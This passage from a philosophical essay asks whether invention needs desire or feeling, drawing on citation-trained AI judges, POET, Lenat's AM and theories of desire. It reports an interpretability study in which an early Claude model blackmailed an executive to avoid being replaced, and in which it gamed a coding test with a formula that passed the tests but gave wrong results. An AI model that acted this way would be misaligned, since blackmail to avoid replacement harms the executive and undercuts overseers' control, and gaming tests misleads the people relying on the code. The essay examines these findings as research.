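Now suppose the cook decides that nobody ought to eat more than two portions of bread a day. We add the constraint *x* ≤ 2, and the best diet becomes two portions of each, at £6. We still find it by the same method. Once someone has written down the requirements, it is a matter of fact which diets meet them and which of those is cheapest.

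This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a system must care how things should be in order to work out how to make them that way. But it does not explain where the requirements came from. In the example, a cook decided that people were eating too much bread, which the arithmetic would not have shown.

### Learning taste from citations

A standard can also come from many people who never wrote it down. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to teach language models which research ideas are worth pursuing, based on how often scientists had cited each other's papers.

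They drew 720,341 pairs from a pool of 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same specialism and roughly the same date. The more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A paper with 100 citations, for example, could not be paired with one that had 80, because its lead was only 20 per cent of its total.

The training then had two stages:

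1. A model called Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons about them and picks the one it predicts has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads one paper and proposes several ideas for following it up. The judge compares each idea with all the others, and the reward for an idea is the proportion of these comparisons that it wins. If there are four ideas and one of them beats two of its three rivals, it gets a reward of two thirds.

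Tong and colleagues tested the judge by showing it each pair in both orders, and gave it credit only if it was right both times. Guessing at random each time would therefore score about 25 per cent. These results are for the larger of their two main models.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
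| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The judge wasn't trained on any of the test papers from 2025, so it wasn't just repeating memorised citation counts. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved on physics, from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent. The training still helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, so the judge had learned more than which universities get cited. But the main test was made easier by the fact that one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without this training.

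Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Each pair gave the judge one yes-or-no answer, so the citation data contained at most about 90 kilobytes of information, less than many photo files. Nearly everything else the judge had learned, including how to read an abstract, came from its earlier training on text, and much of its taste may have come from there too.

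The results for the second model support the same conclusion. Three other language models compared its ideas with those of its untrained version, and chose the trained version's 81.5 per cent of the time. When Tong and colleagues instead trained it with a judge that had learned nothing from citations, the three models still chose its ideas 73 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with a reasonably competent judge, and a smaller part came from the citations.

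Nobody carried out any of the ideas. This is a serious gap because, in an earlier experiment, the ratings of machine-written proposals fell when experts turned them into finished projects. The three models that did the judging also supplied the rival ideas in a further comparison. Scientific Thinker won that comparison 54.2 per cent of the time on average, but it lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

Citations are an imperfect measure of a good idea, even when they are predicted correctly. Papers on fashionable subjects and handy tools attract extra citations, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few at first. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A judge of this kind would have been correct to predict few citations for Mendel, and learning from it would have steered a system away from genetics. The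 problem is probably worst for transformational ideas, because they change a field's standards for what is interesting.

The experiment weakens the view that an optimiser merely carries out its programmer's wishes. Tong and colleagues chose citations as the measure without knowing, or needing to know, what makes a paper attractive to other scientists. A doctoral student picks up taste in a similar way, from what supervisors praise and colleagues discuss. But the student may come to think that the whole field is asking the wrong questions, and the judge's training would not reward the judge for reaching that conclusion.

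### Finding a problem

Goals sometimes form during the work. Simon gave the example of an oil painter who puts some paint on a canvas, sees a pattern in it, and gets a new idea of what the picture should be.

Keith Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi observed something similar. In 1964 they brought 31 art students, one at a time, into a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student had an hour to choose some objects, arrange them and draw them.

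About half the students quickly settled on an arrangement of objects and spent the rest of the hour drawing it. The others picked objects up, turned them over, swapped them, and rubbed out what they had drawn. Some went on like this for 50 minutes and had to rush to finish. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi called this "problem finding", because the students were still working out what the drawing should be about.

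According to *Problem finding in art*, a blog post from the Dutch arts university HKU, five professors helped judge which drawings were more creative, and the problem finders did better. Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about exhibitions, sales and jobs. The problem finders had been far more successful, and eight of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding had given up art altogether.

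Csikszentmihalyi concluded that finding problems involves "deeper layers of being than reason alone". The experiment can't establish that, because the students' behaviour distinguished the two groups, and a program could also try many arrangements before choosing one. With so few students, it is also hard to know whether problem finding led to success. Those who cared most about art may have both experimented more in the studio and persevered longer in a difficult career. If so, caring would matter a good deal, but as a reason to persevere.

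Even the problem finders had been told to draw a still life, so they chose a problem within a task that somebody else had set. Most scientists and engineers work this way too. We can therefore ask how much of the problem a machine's designers leave open, rather than whether the machine finds its own problems.

### Programs that set their own tasks

Douglas Lenat gave AM, a program he completed at Stanford in 1976, no particular problem to solve. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly to do with sets, and roughly 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and deciding which were interesting. One rule was to take an operation on two things and see what happens when both are the same, which turns multiplication into squaring. AM kept a ranked list of things to investigate and always worked on the most promising. It arrived at prime numbers and at the conjecture that every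 even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742.

Lenat's program AM seemed to decide for itself what was worth thinking about. But Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's descriptions did not match the program. They could not tell how much of its success came from general rules, and some of the important steps seemed to depend on rules written specifically for them. Lenat and John Seely Brown also came to think that AM had benefited from being written in Lisp. Many short Lisp programs happen to correspond to mathematical ideas, so small random changes to them often produced something meaningful. Lenat hadn't told AM to find prime numbers, but he had given it a starting point that made finding them likely.

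A more recent program makes its problems harder as it learns to solve them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course. The program begins with flat ground and repeats the following steps:

1. It selects the courses on which the current walker does well enough, and makes altered copies of them, for instance with a wider gap or a taller stump.
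2. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and favours those that differ from earlier ones.
3. It trains a separate neural network to control the walker on each course.
4. From time to time it tries each network on the other courses, and transfers it if it does better there.

An earlier method by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, one of POET's creators, deleted any new maze that none of its existing programs could solve. POET keeps a course that is slightly too hard for all its current walkers if one of them seems likely to learn it with practice.

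POET invented and solved courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch. Wang and colleagues also could not reach these solutions by making a course steadily harder until it matched POET's. Transferring walkers between courses was essential, because what a walker learned on one course was sometimes what it needed on another. According to *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), walkers learned ways of moving that they would not otherwise have found.

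Wang and colleagues took the idea from evolution, which produces problems as well as solutions. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), gives the example of leaves on trees. Evolution produced the trees, which created the problem of reaching and eating their leaves. It also produced giraffes and caterpillars, which solve that problem in different ways.

POET shows that a person doesn't have to choose each problem. But people decided that the courses would contain gaps, stumps and rough ground, and that the aim was to walk across them, so the program could never generate a swimming problem. Wang and colleagues recognise this limit and write that the reward would eventually have to change in a truly open-ended process.

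Interesting problems are also harder to identify than difficult ones. OMNI, a system that Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune published in 2023, uses a language model to choose tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. This helps avoid endless trivial variations, but the language model's standard for what is interesting comes from text that people wrote.

Minimo, which Gabriel Poesia and colleagues described in 2024, learns without human examples. It starts with the axioms of a small area of mathematics, such as arithmetic, then proposes statements and tries to prove them. Its training favours conjectures that are difficult for it at the time but still provable, so both its conjectures and its proofs become more advanced. Nobody has to supply the problems, but difficulty is a poor guide to importance. For example, some true statements about the digits of one enormous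 number are very hard to prove but of no interest to mathematicians.

### Believing something before the evidence supports it

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and management, argue that inventors can act on beliefs that the data do not yet support, whereas systems trained on past data cannot, because they predict what is likely from what people have already written or done. Their main example is powered flight. Around 1900 many experts thought it was impossible or very far off, and a system trained on their writings would presumably have predicted the same. The Wright brothers believed otherwise. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to obtain measurements that nobody had.

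Felin and Holweg are right that the Wright brothers' theory helped them decide which experiments to do. But they may not have needed a belief that went beyond the evidence, since birds fly and people had already flown in gliders. An inventor who thinks an idea will probably fail can still have a good reason to try it, for the same reason that a lever with only a 20 per cent chance of paying out is worth testing when there are many pulls left. Conviction also didn't help the many people who believed in perpetual motion machines as strongly as the Wrights believed in aeroplanes.

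The argument also treats a system's training data as the limit of what it can learn. That may be fair for a language model that only answers a question, but a search with a scorer produces new data each time it tests a candidate. The results of 2026 count against the idea that such systems can only repeat what experts believe. Many mathematicians expected Erdős's conjecture about unit distances to be true, so the model's training text presumably favoured it too, but the model found a counterexample.

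A weaker version of Felin and Holweg's claim is more plausible. Someone had to think flight was worth attempting for years before there was any score to improve. POET's rule for keeping unsolved courses does something similar, mechanically and on a small scale, but only one step ahead.

### A question as good as Riemann's

Less than a week after the news that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved, a researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity. The researcher said this was why no AI had ever independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis.

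Häggström accused his colleague of moving the goalposts. He joked that when AI starts building a swarm of structures around the Sun to collect its energy, the colleague will call this simple engineering and ask why AI hasn't colonised the Milky Way. He also thought the colleague was confusing creativity in general with creativity that appealed to his own tastes.

His best reply is that such prestige takes years to acquire, and by his account the best AI models have been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year. The history of the Riemann hypothesis supports him. Riemann mentioned it in an 1859 paper, tried briefly to prove it, and moved on because he didn't need it for his immediate purpose. David Hilbert didn't put it on his famous list of problems until 1900. Someone reading Riemann's paper in 1860 could hardly have known how famous the question would become.

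This shows that the colleague's evidence is worthless so far, but it doesn't show that AI can pose great questions. We could learn something about that in less than 40 years. If mathematicians start working on conjectures from AI systems because they find them interesting, and solving them leads to other results, that would be good early evidence that it can. If they keep ignoring such conjectures while using AI to answer their own, the colleague may turn out to be right, even though the reason given was a bad one.

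### Where human wants came from

The objection that an optimiser's goals are borrowed assumes that a goal from outside isn't really one's own. But if we question a person as Guckelsberger and colleagues question The Painting Fool, we soon trace the person's goals to outside sources too. Art Fry wanted a better bookmark so that he could find his hymns and sing with the choir, presumably because he liked music or thought that worship mattered. Other people taught him the hymns and the religion, and his capacity to enjoy music has something to do with how human brains evolved.

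Fry could have chosen some of these wants, but he would have needed other wants or standards to guide the choice. The chain can't go back for ever, because there was a time before anything wanted anything. It's also hard to see how someone could choose their first values without already having values to choose by. On the ordinary scientific account, the chain ends with natural selection, which has no author. Animals that sought food and company left more descendants, who inherited the tendency to seek them. If human goals ultimately arose in this way, then not all goals come from a being with values.

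If God gave people their desires, as a believer might reply, then human goals also come from a designer, and the objection would apply to us at least as much as to machines.

A critic could instead claim only that goals exist *in* beings with values, whatever process made those beings. The aim of making a good antenna would then belong to the engineers, not the program. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that invention needs a goal, since wings evolved before any being could want them.

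Fry still differs from the antenna program in that engineers gave the program its objective for a purpose of their own, whereas natural selection had no purpose in giving people a taste for music. But people also receive goals from others who have purposes. A teacher may train a gifted pupil to compose only to win prizes for the school, and the pupil's music can still be original.

The pupil can decide that prizes are silly and write something else. People have many wants and standards, which often conflict, and they use some of them to criticise others. A goal that comes from outside can become someone's own if they can examine it and either keep it or give it up. The antenna program can't do this because it has only one criterion and nothing to judge it by. POET changes its courses but doesn't evaluate whether walking is worthwhile.

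So the critic is right that the program has no view about what should exist, and that somebody had to want an antenna before anyone would build a program to design one. But nothing in the engineers' wish for a strong signal suggested a crooked wire. If they had all lost interest while the program was running, it would have produced the same antenna.

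## Do present AI systems lack desires?

It is hard to find anything in the antenna program that could count as a desire, but the AI systems behind the discoveries of 2026 are a more complicated case. If Claude wanted to settle the Jacobian conjecture, its counterexample is no better evidence that a system can invent without desire than Art Fry's bookmark is.

Anyone who cites these discoveries to show that desire is unnecessary must first show that the systems had no desires. Equally, anyone who argued that Claude must have desires, because it invents and invention takes desire, would be assuming the point in dispute. To get any further, we need to know what it takes to have a desire, and then look at how the systems work.

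### Tea, tennis and dopamine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will usually make herself a cup. Until she has it, she will feel an urge to get it, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the desire and which only tend to accompany it. Timothy Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) groups the main answers by whether they treat action, pleasure or learning as essential.

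According to the simplest form of the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter and doesn't want to, so a better version, close to Stalnaker's, requires a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring the thing about. Even this version is too broad, because a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will make him double fault may become so nervous that he serves that way without wanting to. Some philosophers therefore say that a desire must have the function of producing the action, and the player's belief about his serve has no such function.

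By this standard, a chess engine wants to win if its ratings of moves count as beliefs. It plays the move it rates most likely to lead to a win, and the function of those ratings is to choose moves.

The pleasure theory gives the opposite answer, since we have no good reason to think that a chess engine enjoys anything. Galen Strawson defends this theory by imagining beings who could never act but would feel pleased or displeased by what happened. Some people with severe neurological injuries may be like this, and it seems wrong to say that they want nothing. This is a good objection to the action theory, but it doesn't show that a being that acts must also feel something to have desires.

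Schroeder thinks that action and pleasure are both effects of desire. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he relied on evidence that a single dopamine-releasing brain system contributes to action, pleasure and attention. Rats without this system can still enjoy tastes, which suggests that the system causes pleasure but isn't pleasure itself. Schroeder argues that the system's output is a learning signal, which makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning.

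On Schroeder's theory, something unable to move or feel could have desires, provided that it could represent things and learn from reward. According to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Schroeder also thinks desires are never themselves conscious. The reviewer objects that, on this theory, a hungry child reaching for a bread roll would want it only as a means to ends such as steady blood sugar. About 14 per cent of dopamine cells in the midbrain also respond to unpleasant things such as pain, at least when the animal might be able to control them. Dopamine therefore seems to signal opportunity or challenge more than getting what one wants.

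### What each theory says about machines

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Schroeder counts this as desire only if the learner also represents what earns the reward. A program that gets one point for each game it wins may adjust its play without representing winning at all.

Schroeder's theory also has the odd consequence that a language model could have many desires during training but none once it stops learning from reward, which normally happens before developers put it to work. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) instead identifies a desire with the reward system's expectation of reward. On that view, a program such as AlphaGo might go on wanting to win after training, because it still estimates its chances of winning.

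In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin also thinks the way a system learned matters, though he is writing about agency. He argues that reinforcement learners are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn to copy correct answers, are not. Both learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but a reinforcement learner also exploits the effects of its outputs on its later inputs. For example, a robot in a maze can turn left now because that will bring it to a door later, whereas a program that labels photographs doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

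In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin adds that learning systems may be capable of acting for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. AlphaGo is a plausible case, because it learned partly by playing against itself and looks ahead before it moves.

Language models are harder to classify because they go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next word in texts that people wrote, which is much like copying correct answers, and many then learn from reward. On Butlin's account, a network could therefore become an agent during training. He has also questioned whether the inhabitants of Smallville, the simulated town, are agents, because each chooses its actions by querying a language model. Sorbonne Université course slides describe his dispute with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini as a disagreement about how rich a state's role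 must be to count as a genuine desire.

| System | Disposed to act on its predictions? | Feels a pull? | Uses representations to learn from reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, if its ratings of moves count as beliefs | No reason to think so | No, if its settings are fixed before the game |
| Reinforcement learner | Often, especially if it plans ahead | No reason to think so in simple cases | Yes during training, if it represents what earns the reward |
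| Language model | Often, when it is working on a task | Disputed | Possibly during reward training, but not once learning stops |

The action theory seems the most useful here. A model that spends hours on a conjecture, drops the approaches that fail and tries others is hard to describe without saying it is trying to settle the conjecture. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs and desires gives us some reason to attribute them to language models, though further evidence could overturn it. The paper recommends more caution about attributing consciousness, which is a more demanding claim.

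Carruthers (2025) argues in *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire* that the ordinary word "desire" covers two very different states: goals and intentions, and desires that resemble emotions. Present systems probably have something like goals. If they do, the theorems of 2026 can't show that invention needs no functional desire, and the antenna is much better evidence that it doesn't. The theorems could still show that invention needs no emotion, unless the models also have something like emotions.

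### Desperation in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic looked for emotions inside one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and proceeded as follows:

1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character felt it but the text never named it.
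2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons.
3. They averaged this activity over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across the different emotions. The result is a list of numbers called an emotion vector, which describes how the model's activity differs when that emotion is involved.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral conversations.

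The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its words. The researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a message from a user who claimed to have taken the painkiller Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding or subtracting a small amount of one while the model was running, which they call steering. In one experiment, the model chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity a score like a chess rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual chess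 scale, this means the model would choose an activity about 77% of the time instead of 50%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303.

In a second experiment, an early version of the model managed a fictional company's email. It read that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the model resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time, though the released version rarely does this. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 per cent, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. A large amount of "angry" made the model tell the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret for blackmail.

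In the experiment closest to invention, the model had a programming task it couldn't complete honestly. It had to write a function that added up lists of numbers, and one test required an answer about five times faster than the best ordinary method could give. But the numbers in every test list happened to rise in equal steps, so a formula could give the total almost instantly. A program using the formula would pass the tests but give wrong totals for many other lists, much as GenProg's empty list passed the tests for a sorting program.

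The "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active once the trick had worked. Without steering, the model used the trick 30 per cent of the time. Steering it slightly towards desperation raised this to 100 per cent, and steering it equally far away lowered it to zero. Across seven such tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it.

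This looks much like Petroski's account of dissatisfaction. During the model's training, the "frustrated" vector also became active when a document's numbering lacked the full stops the task required. Evidently, something like annoyance can accompany a fault in a model's work, and something like desperation can change the solution it chooses.

But desperation made the solution worse for anyone who wanted a function that adds up lists. The steering experiments tested preferences, blackmail, cheating, flattery and harshness, so we can't tell from them whether any vector makes a model more original. They also used an older model than the ones that found the counterexamples and proofs of 2026. Other researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere, though. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work in which Zou and others altered how often a model refused requests, and a study by Soligo and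 others of expressions of distress in Google's models.

### Whose desperation?

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any subjective experience. They give several reasons to be cautious about comparing the patterns with human emotions. The model has no heartbeat or hormones. Its vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, characters in stories and Claude.

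The last of these raises the possibility that the model represents desperation only as a novelist does. A novelist can write convincingly about a blackmailer without wanting to blackmail anyone. The researchers accept the comparison, and describe Claude as a character that the underlying model has learned to write. Unlike a character in a novel, however, Claude can take actions such as sending an email. The researchers argue that the model carries out its tasks by playing this character, so the character's emotions affect what actually happens.

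That is a good reason to take the patterns seriously when predicting what a model will do, but it doesn't show what has the desires. They might belong to the network, the character, or one particular conversation. A paper Butlin co-wrote, listed on his PhilPeople page, compares several such candidates without assuming that any of them has a mind.

What models write is weak evidence of whether they have desires. Adding the "desperate" vector sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so something like an emotion may influence a proof even if it reads as dispassionate. And a model that writes about its excitement may only be imitating the people whose texts it learned from.

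### Nothing at stake

Hanne De Jaegher would say that these patterns leave out what makes anything matter. De Jaegher's *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* starts with a Belgian radio programme on which the Dutch musician Eric de Jong played a Baroque song made by AI. De Jong called it a kind of average of all Baroque music, and took this as a sign that human musicians are more generic than they think.

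De Jaegher disagrees about the musicians. Like Guckelsberger and colleagues, she starts from the fact that living things must maintain themselves, which makes food and poison relevant to them in a way that other things aren't. Concerns less tied to survival also make things relevant. When she wants to walk in the forest more often, she notices hiking boots and bear spray that she would have ignored before, and might call a friend. In her view, true creativity comes from things mattering, and nothing matters to an AI system because it isn't alive and has no will to survive.

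Claude appeared to be protecting its own existence when it resorted to blackmail, but that doesn't refute this view. Claude doesn't have to find electricity or repair its own hardware, and it learned from many stories how a threatened character behaves. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract from AI & Humanity, similarly proposes that complex desires must be built out of simpler ones. It suggests that AlphaGo, and perhaps today's language models, lack these simpler desires and so don't "really care".

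Her claim about survival is more plausible as an account of how human concerns began than as a definition of concern. Human concerns probably grew out of the need to stay alive, but people now care about many things that don't help them survive, and some die for them. If a concern can outlast its connection with survival, we need a further argument to show that it couldn't have begun without one.

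Her view that AI only predicts and averages is also too simple for the mathematics of 2026, since the unit distance counterexample contradicted what many experts believed. Her criticism may be fair for music, which has no proof checker to pick out the one strange song worth keeping.

If she is right that nothing matters to AI systems, then a system to which nothing matters produced the counterexample, a new and valuable result. That supports the view that invention needs no desire. She can reply that the result wasn't truly creative, but that would be a claim about what should be called "creative", and the system would still have produced the result.

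### Copying the work of a feeling

Functionalists hold that a state counts as a desire because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes one such account, on which desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action. If that is correct, a silicon system could have desires without being alive, just as an artificial heart can pump blood.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that another process could serve the same function as a feeling. They describe a planner that runs on predictions and scores. It wants many things, but when a plan fails it only changes its predictions and needs no painful feeling. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that pain began as something like a thermostat, a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage before any brain was involved. If so, the function existed before the feeling. A functionalist can accept that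 such a planner has desires, because its goals still steer what it does. On that view, anything it invented would come from a system that has desires but no feelings.

In a thought experiment, a machine matches every causal step in Fry's invention of the sticky bookmark but feels nothing. When a scrap of paper falls out of its hymnal, an internal state directs it to the problem, as annoyance directed Fry. That state triggers a memory search that turns up the weak glue, and every later step happens as it did at 3M. The machine ends up with the same sticky notes, so feeling wasn't necessary to produce them.

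The argument assumes that such a machine is possible. Many functionalists would deny this, because if annoyance consists entirely in its function, a machine that fully reproduced that function would be annoyed too. Someone who thinks only living things can feel should find the machine easier to imagine, and so has more reason to accept the conclusion.

The argument also assumes that the feeling was not one of the causal steps. If the unpleasantness of losing his place kept Fry working, an unfeeling machine must have something else in its place. We would need evidence that the substitute worked as well, which the thought experiment only stipulates. The patients with frontal damage still enjoyed a food as usual, but their enjoyment no longer guided their choices. They show that feeling can occur without guiding choices, but the argument needs a machine whose choices are guided without feeling.

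Even if we grant both assumptions, the machine still has a state that steers it towards a better bookmark, which is a functional desire. The argument could show that Fry's feelings were unnecessary, but not that he could have done without his wants. The antenna program avoids these difficulties because it exists and doesn't imitate an engineer's thoughts. The thought experiment is useful mainly for work that nobody has automated in this way, such as noticing that a lost hymn is a problem worth solving.

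### Does invention show that a system can feel?

Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin says sentience is arguably sufficient, and may be necessary, for moral status, which means that a being's interests count for their own sake. If invention were evidence of sentience, the theorems of 2026 would affect how people ought to treat the models.

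An invention is stronger evidence of sentience the more likely a sentient system would be to make it, compared with a system without feelings. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is sentient, and it then proves a famous theorem. If a model without feelings was just as likely to prove it, the chance stays at 10 per cent. If a sentient model was twice as likely to prove it, the odds of sentience rise from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a chance of about 18 per cent.

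We have little reason to think that sentience much affects a model's chances of proving a theorem. Natural selection and evolutionary algorithms produce excellent designs without any sign of feeling, and in the experiments on people, good moods made only a small difference to the number and originality of ideas. So a brilliant proof should hardly change our view of whether the model that wrote it can suffer. A failure to invent isn't evidence against sentience either, since newborn babies invent nothing and can plainly feel pain.

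Invention would matter more if agency could also give a system moral status. In a report also listed on PhilPeople, Butlin and his co-authors argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic or both, and that companies should take their welfare seriously now. A model that set its own intermediate goals and pursued them for weeks would give some evidence of agency, but an evolved antenna would not, however original its shape, because we know how the program found it.

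To assess sentience, it is more useful to examine what happens inside a model when an attempt fails than to count the theorems it has proved. Butlin starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. Claude's emotion vectors influence its preferences, so they are at least the right kind of thing to examine. But a state could influence preferences in a system that isn't conscious, and the steering experiments can't establish whether Claude is conscious.

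## Is it creativity if the maker wanted nothing?

Many philosophers accept that something without desires can produce new and valuable things, but deny that it can be creative. In their view, creativity also requires an agent who makes things intentionally. They call this the agency condition.

### Spilled paint and pearls

Berys Gaut, the leading defender of the view that creativity requires agency, imagines someone knocking over a set of paints in a studio. The paints spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original painting. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) quotes his verdict that the person would not be creative, because the painting was "purely the product of luck". Gaut also denies that an oyster is creative when it makes a beautiful new pearl, or a tree when it grows an elegant canopy of leaves. He thinks a tree can't act creatively because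 it has no beliefs or desires and so doesn't act at all.

Spilling paint isn't creative because the resulting painting is an accident, even though the person who spills it is an agent. An oyster doesn't make pearls by accident, since making pearls is something oysters do, but it isn't creative either because it isn't an agent. Brainard makes a similar point about her houseplants, which grow towards the window neither by accident nor intentionally.

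NASA's antenna program is more like the oyster than the spilled paint. It would very probably have found a good antenna if the engineers had run it again, and it did find another when they changed its scoring function. So the case against calling the program creative has to rest on examples like the oyster and the tree. But the oyster may be uncreative simply because its next pearl will be much like its last. That reason doesn't apply to a program that keeps finding designs nobody expected.

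Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes argue that agency matters because to call someone creative is to praise them, and we don't properly praise anyone for something they weren't responsible for. They also appeal to how we talk. If someone called a sunset creative, we would think they were talking nonsense, however beautiful the sunset was.

The argument from praise explains the spilled paint well, because we might be delighted with the painting but wouldn't congratulate the person who tripped. But "creative" may not always express the kind of praise that requires responsibility. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird deny that creativity has to be valuable, because some clearly creative work is worthless and some is wholly bad. Paul and Stokes could reply that we still admire the maker's ingenuity. However, we can admire how a burglar got into a vault without thinking that he deserves any credit.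 If "creative" expresses only this kind of praise, it expresses admiration for an ability, and people already admire the abilities of chess programs.

### Brainard's argument from curiosity

Brainard thinks that creativity requires curiosity as well as agency. Her argument is about the language models that were publicly available in the summer of 2023, and it has roughly these steps:

1. Someone who makes a thing creatively can't know in advance both exactly what she is aiming at and exactly how to achieve it. Brainard takes this "ignorance principle" from Gaut.
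2. Creative work is therefore a kind of exploration, in which the maker gains something such as knowledge or understanding.
3. Creative work is also an exercise of agency.
4. It would be very surprising if the agency had nothing to do with what the maker gains. So the maker must be using her agency to pursue knowledge or understanding.
5. Being motivated to pursue these things is curiosity.
6. The models of 2023 had no such motivation, so they weren't creative.

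She grants these models novelty and perhaps value, including the value of knowledge, since they learn from data.

Brainard supports the first steps with an example of two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book exactly. The other has only a vague idea of what she wants, and tries things out as she goes because she would like to see what she can make. Only the second seems creative.

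But the second carpenter differs from the first in two ways, by improvising and by being curious. We can separate these by imagining a third carpenter, whose customer will pay only for a dollhouse unlike any other. She experiments for weeks and learns a great deal, but she cares about what she learns only because it helps her get paid. She seems just as creative as the second carpenter.

This creates a problem for the step from pursuing knowledge to being curious. If seeking information as a means to something else counts as curiosity, then a program that calculates the value of information is curious too. If it doesn't, then the third carpenter isn't curious, and creativity doesn't require curiosity.

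Brainard's evidence that the models weren't curious is also mixed. When she gave ChatGPT a chance to show curiosity, it replied that it had no preferences. That is weak evidence, because training affects how a model describes itself. She also argues that a model pursues nothing unless someone tells it to. But Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's art students were also doing what they had been told, and some still became absorbed in finding a problem. Her best point is that a model may have picked up preferences from people, but that these preferences don't matter to it. This is close to De Jaegher's view and just as hard to test.

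Another part of Brainard's case is out of date. The philosopher Monroe Beardsley described artists as criticising their own work at every stage. Brainard doubted that GPT-4 could do this because Microsoft researchers had reported that it had no "inner dialogue". Many later models write out their reasoning and revise it before they answer. Brainard said she wasn't speculating about future systems, so these later models don't show that she was wrong about the earlier ones.

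### A sonnet about cheese

Brainard also asks whether a model can be responsible for what it makes. She uses a standard from the philosopher Gary Watson, on which an action is attributable to someone only if it reveals what they stand for. At her request, ChatGPT wrote a sonnet expressing deep appreciation of cheese, but it would be silly to conclude that ChatGPT appreciates cheese.

Susan Wolf, another philosopher, requires a maker who can perceive and appreciate the same world as we do. She gives the example of El Greco, who painted strangely elongated figures. She thinks that if we learned an eye condition had prevented him from seeing them as elongated, our opinion of him should change, even though the paintings would be the same and he would still have painted them intentionally.

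This argument is persuasive about poems and portraits, because we often want to know how the world seems to the person who made them. It is less persuasive about antennas and proofs, which reveal little about what their makers value, even when the makers are human. Wolf's example might still apply to a mathematician who wrote down a correct proof without seeing why it worked, but that mathematician would lack understanding and might want to prove the theorem as much as anyone.

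### Pseudo-creativity

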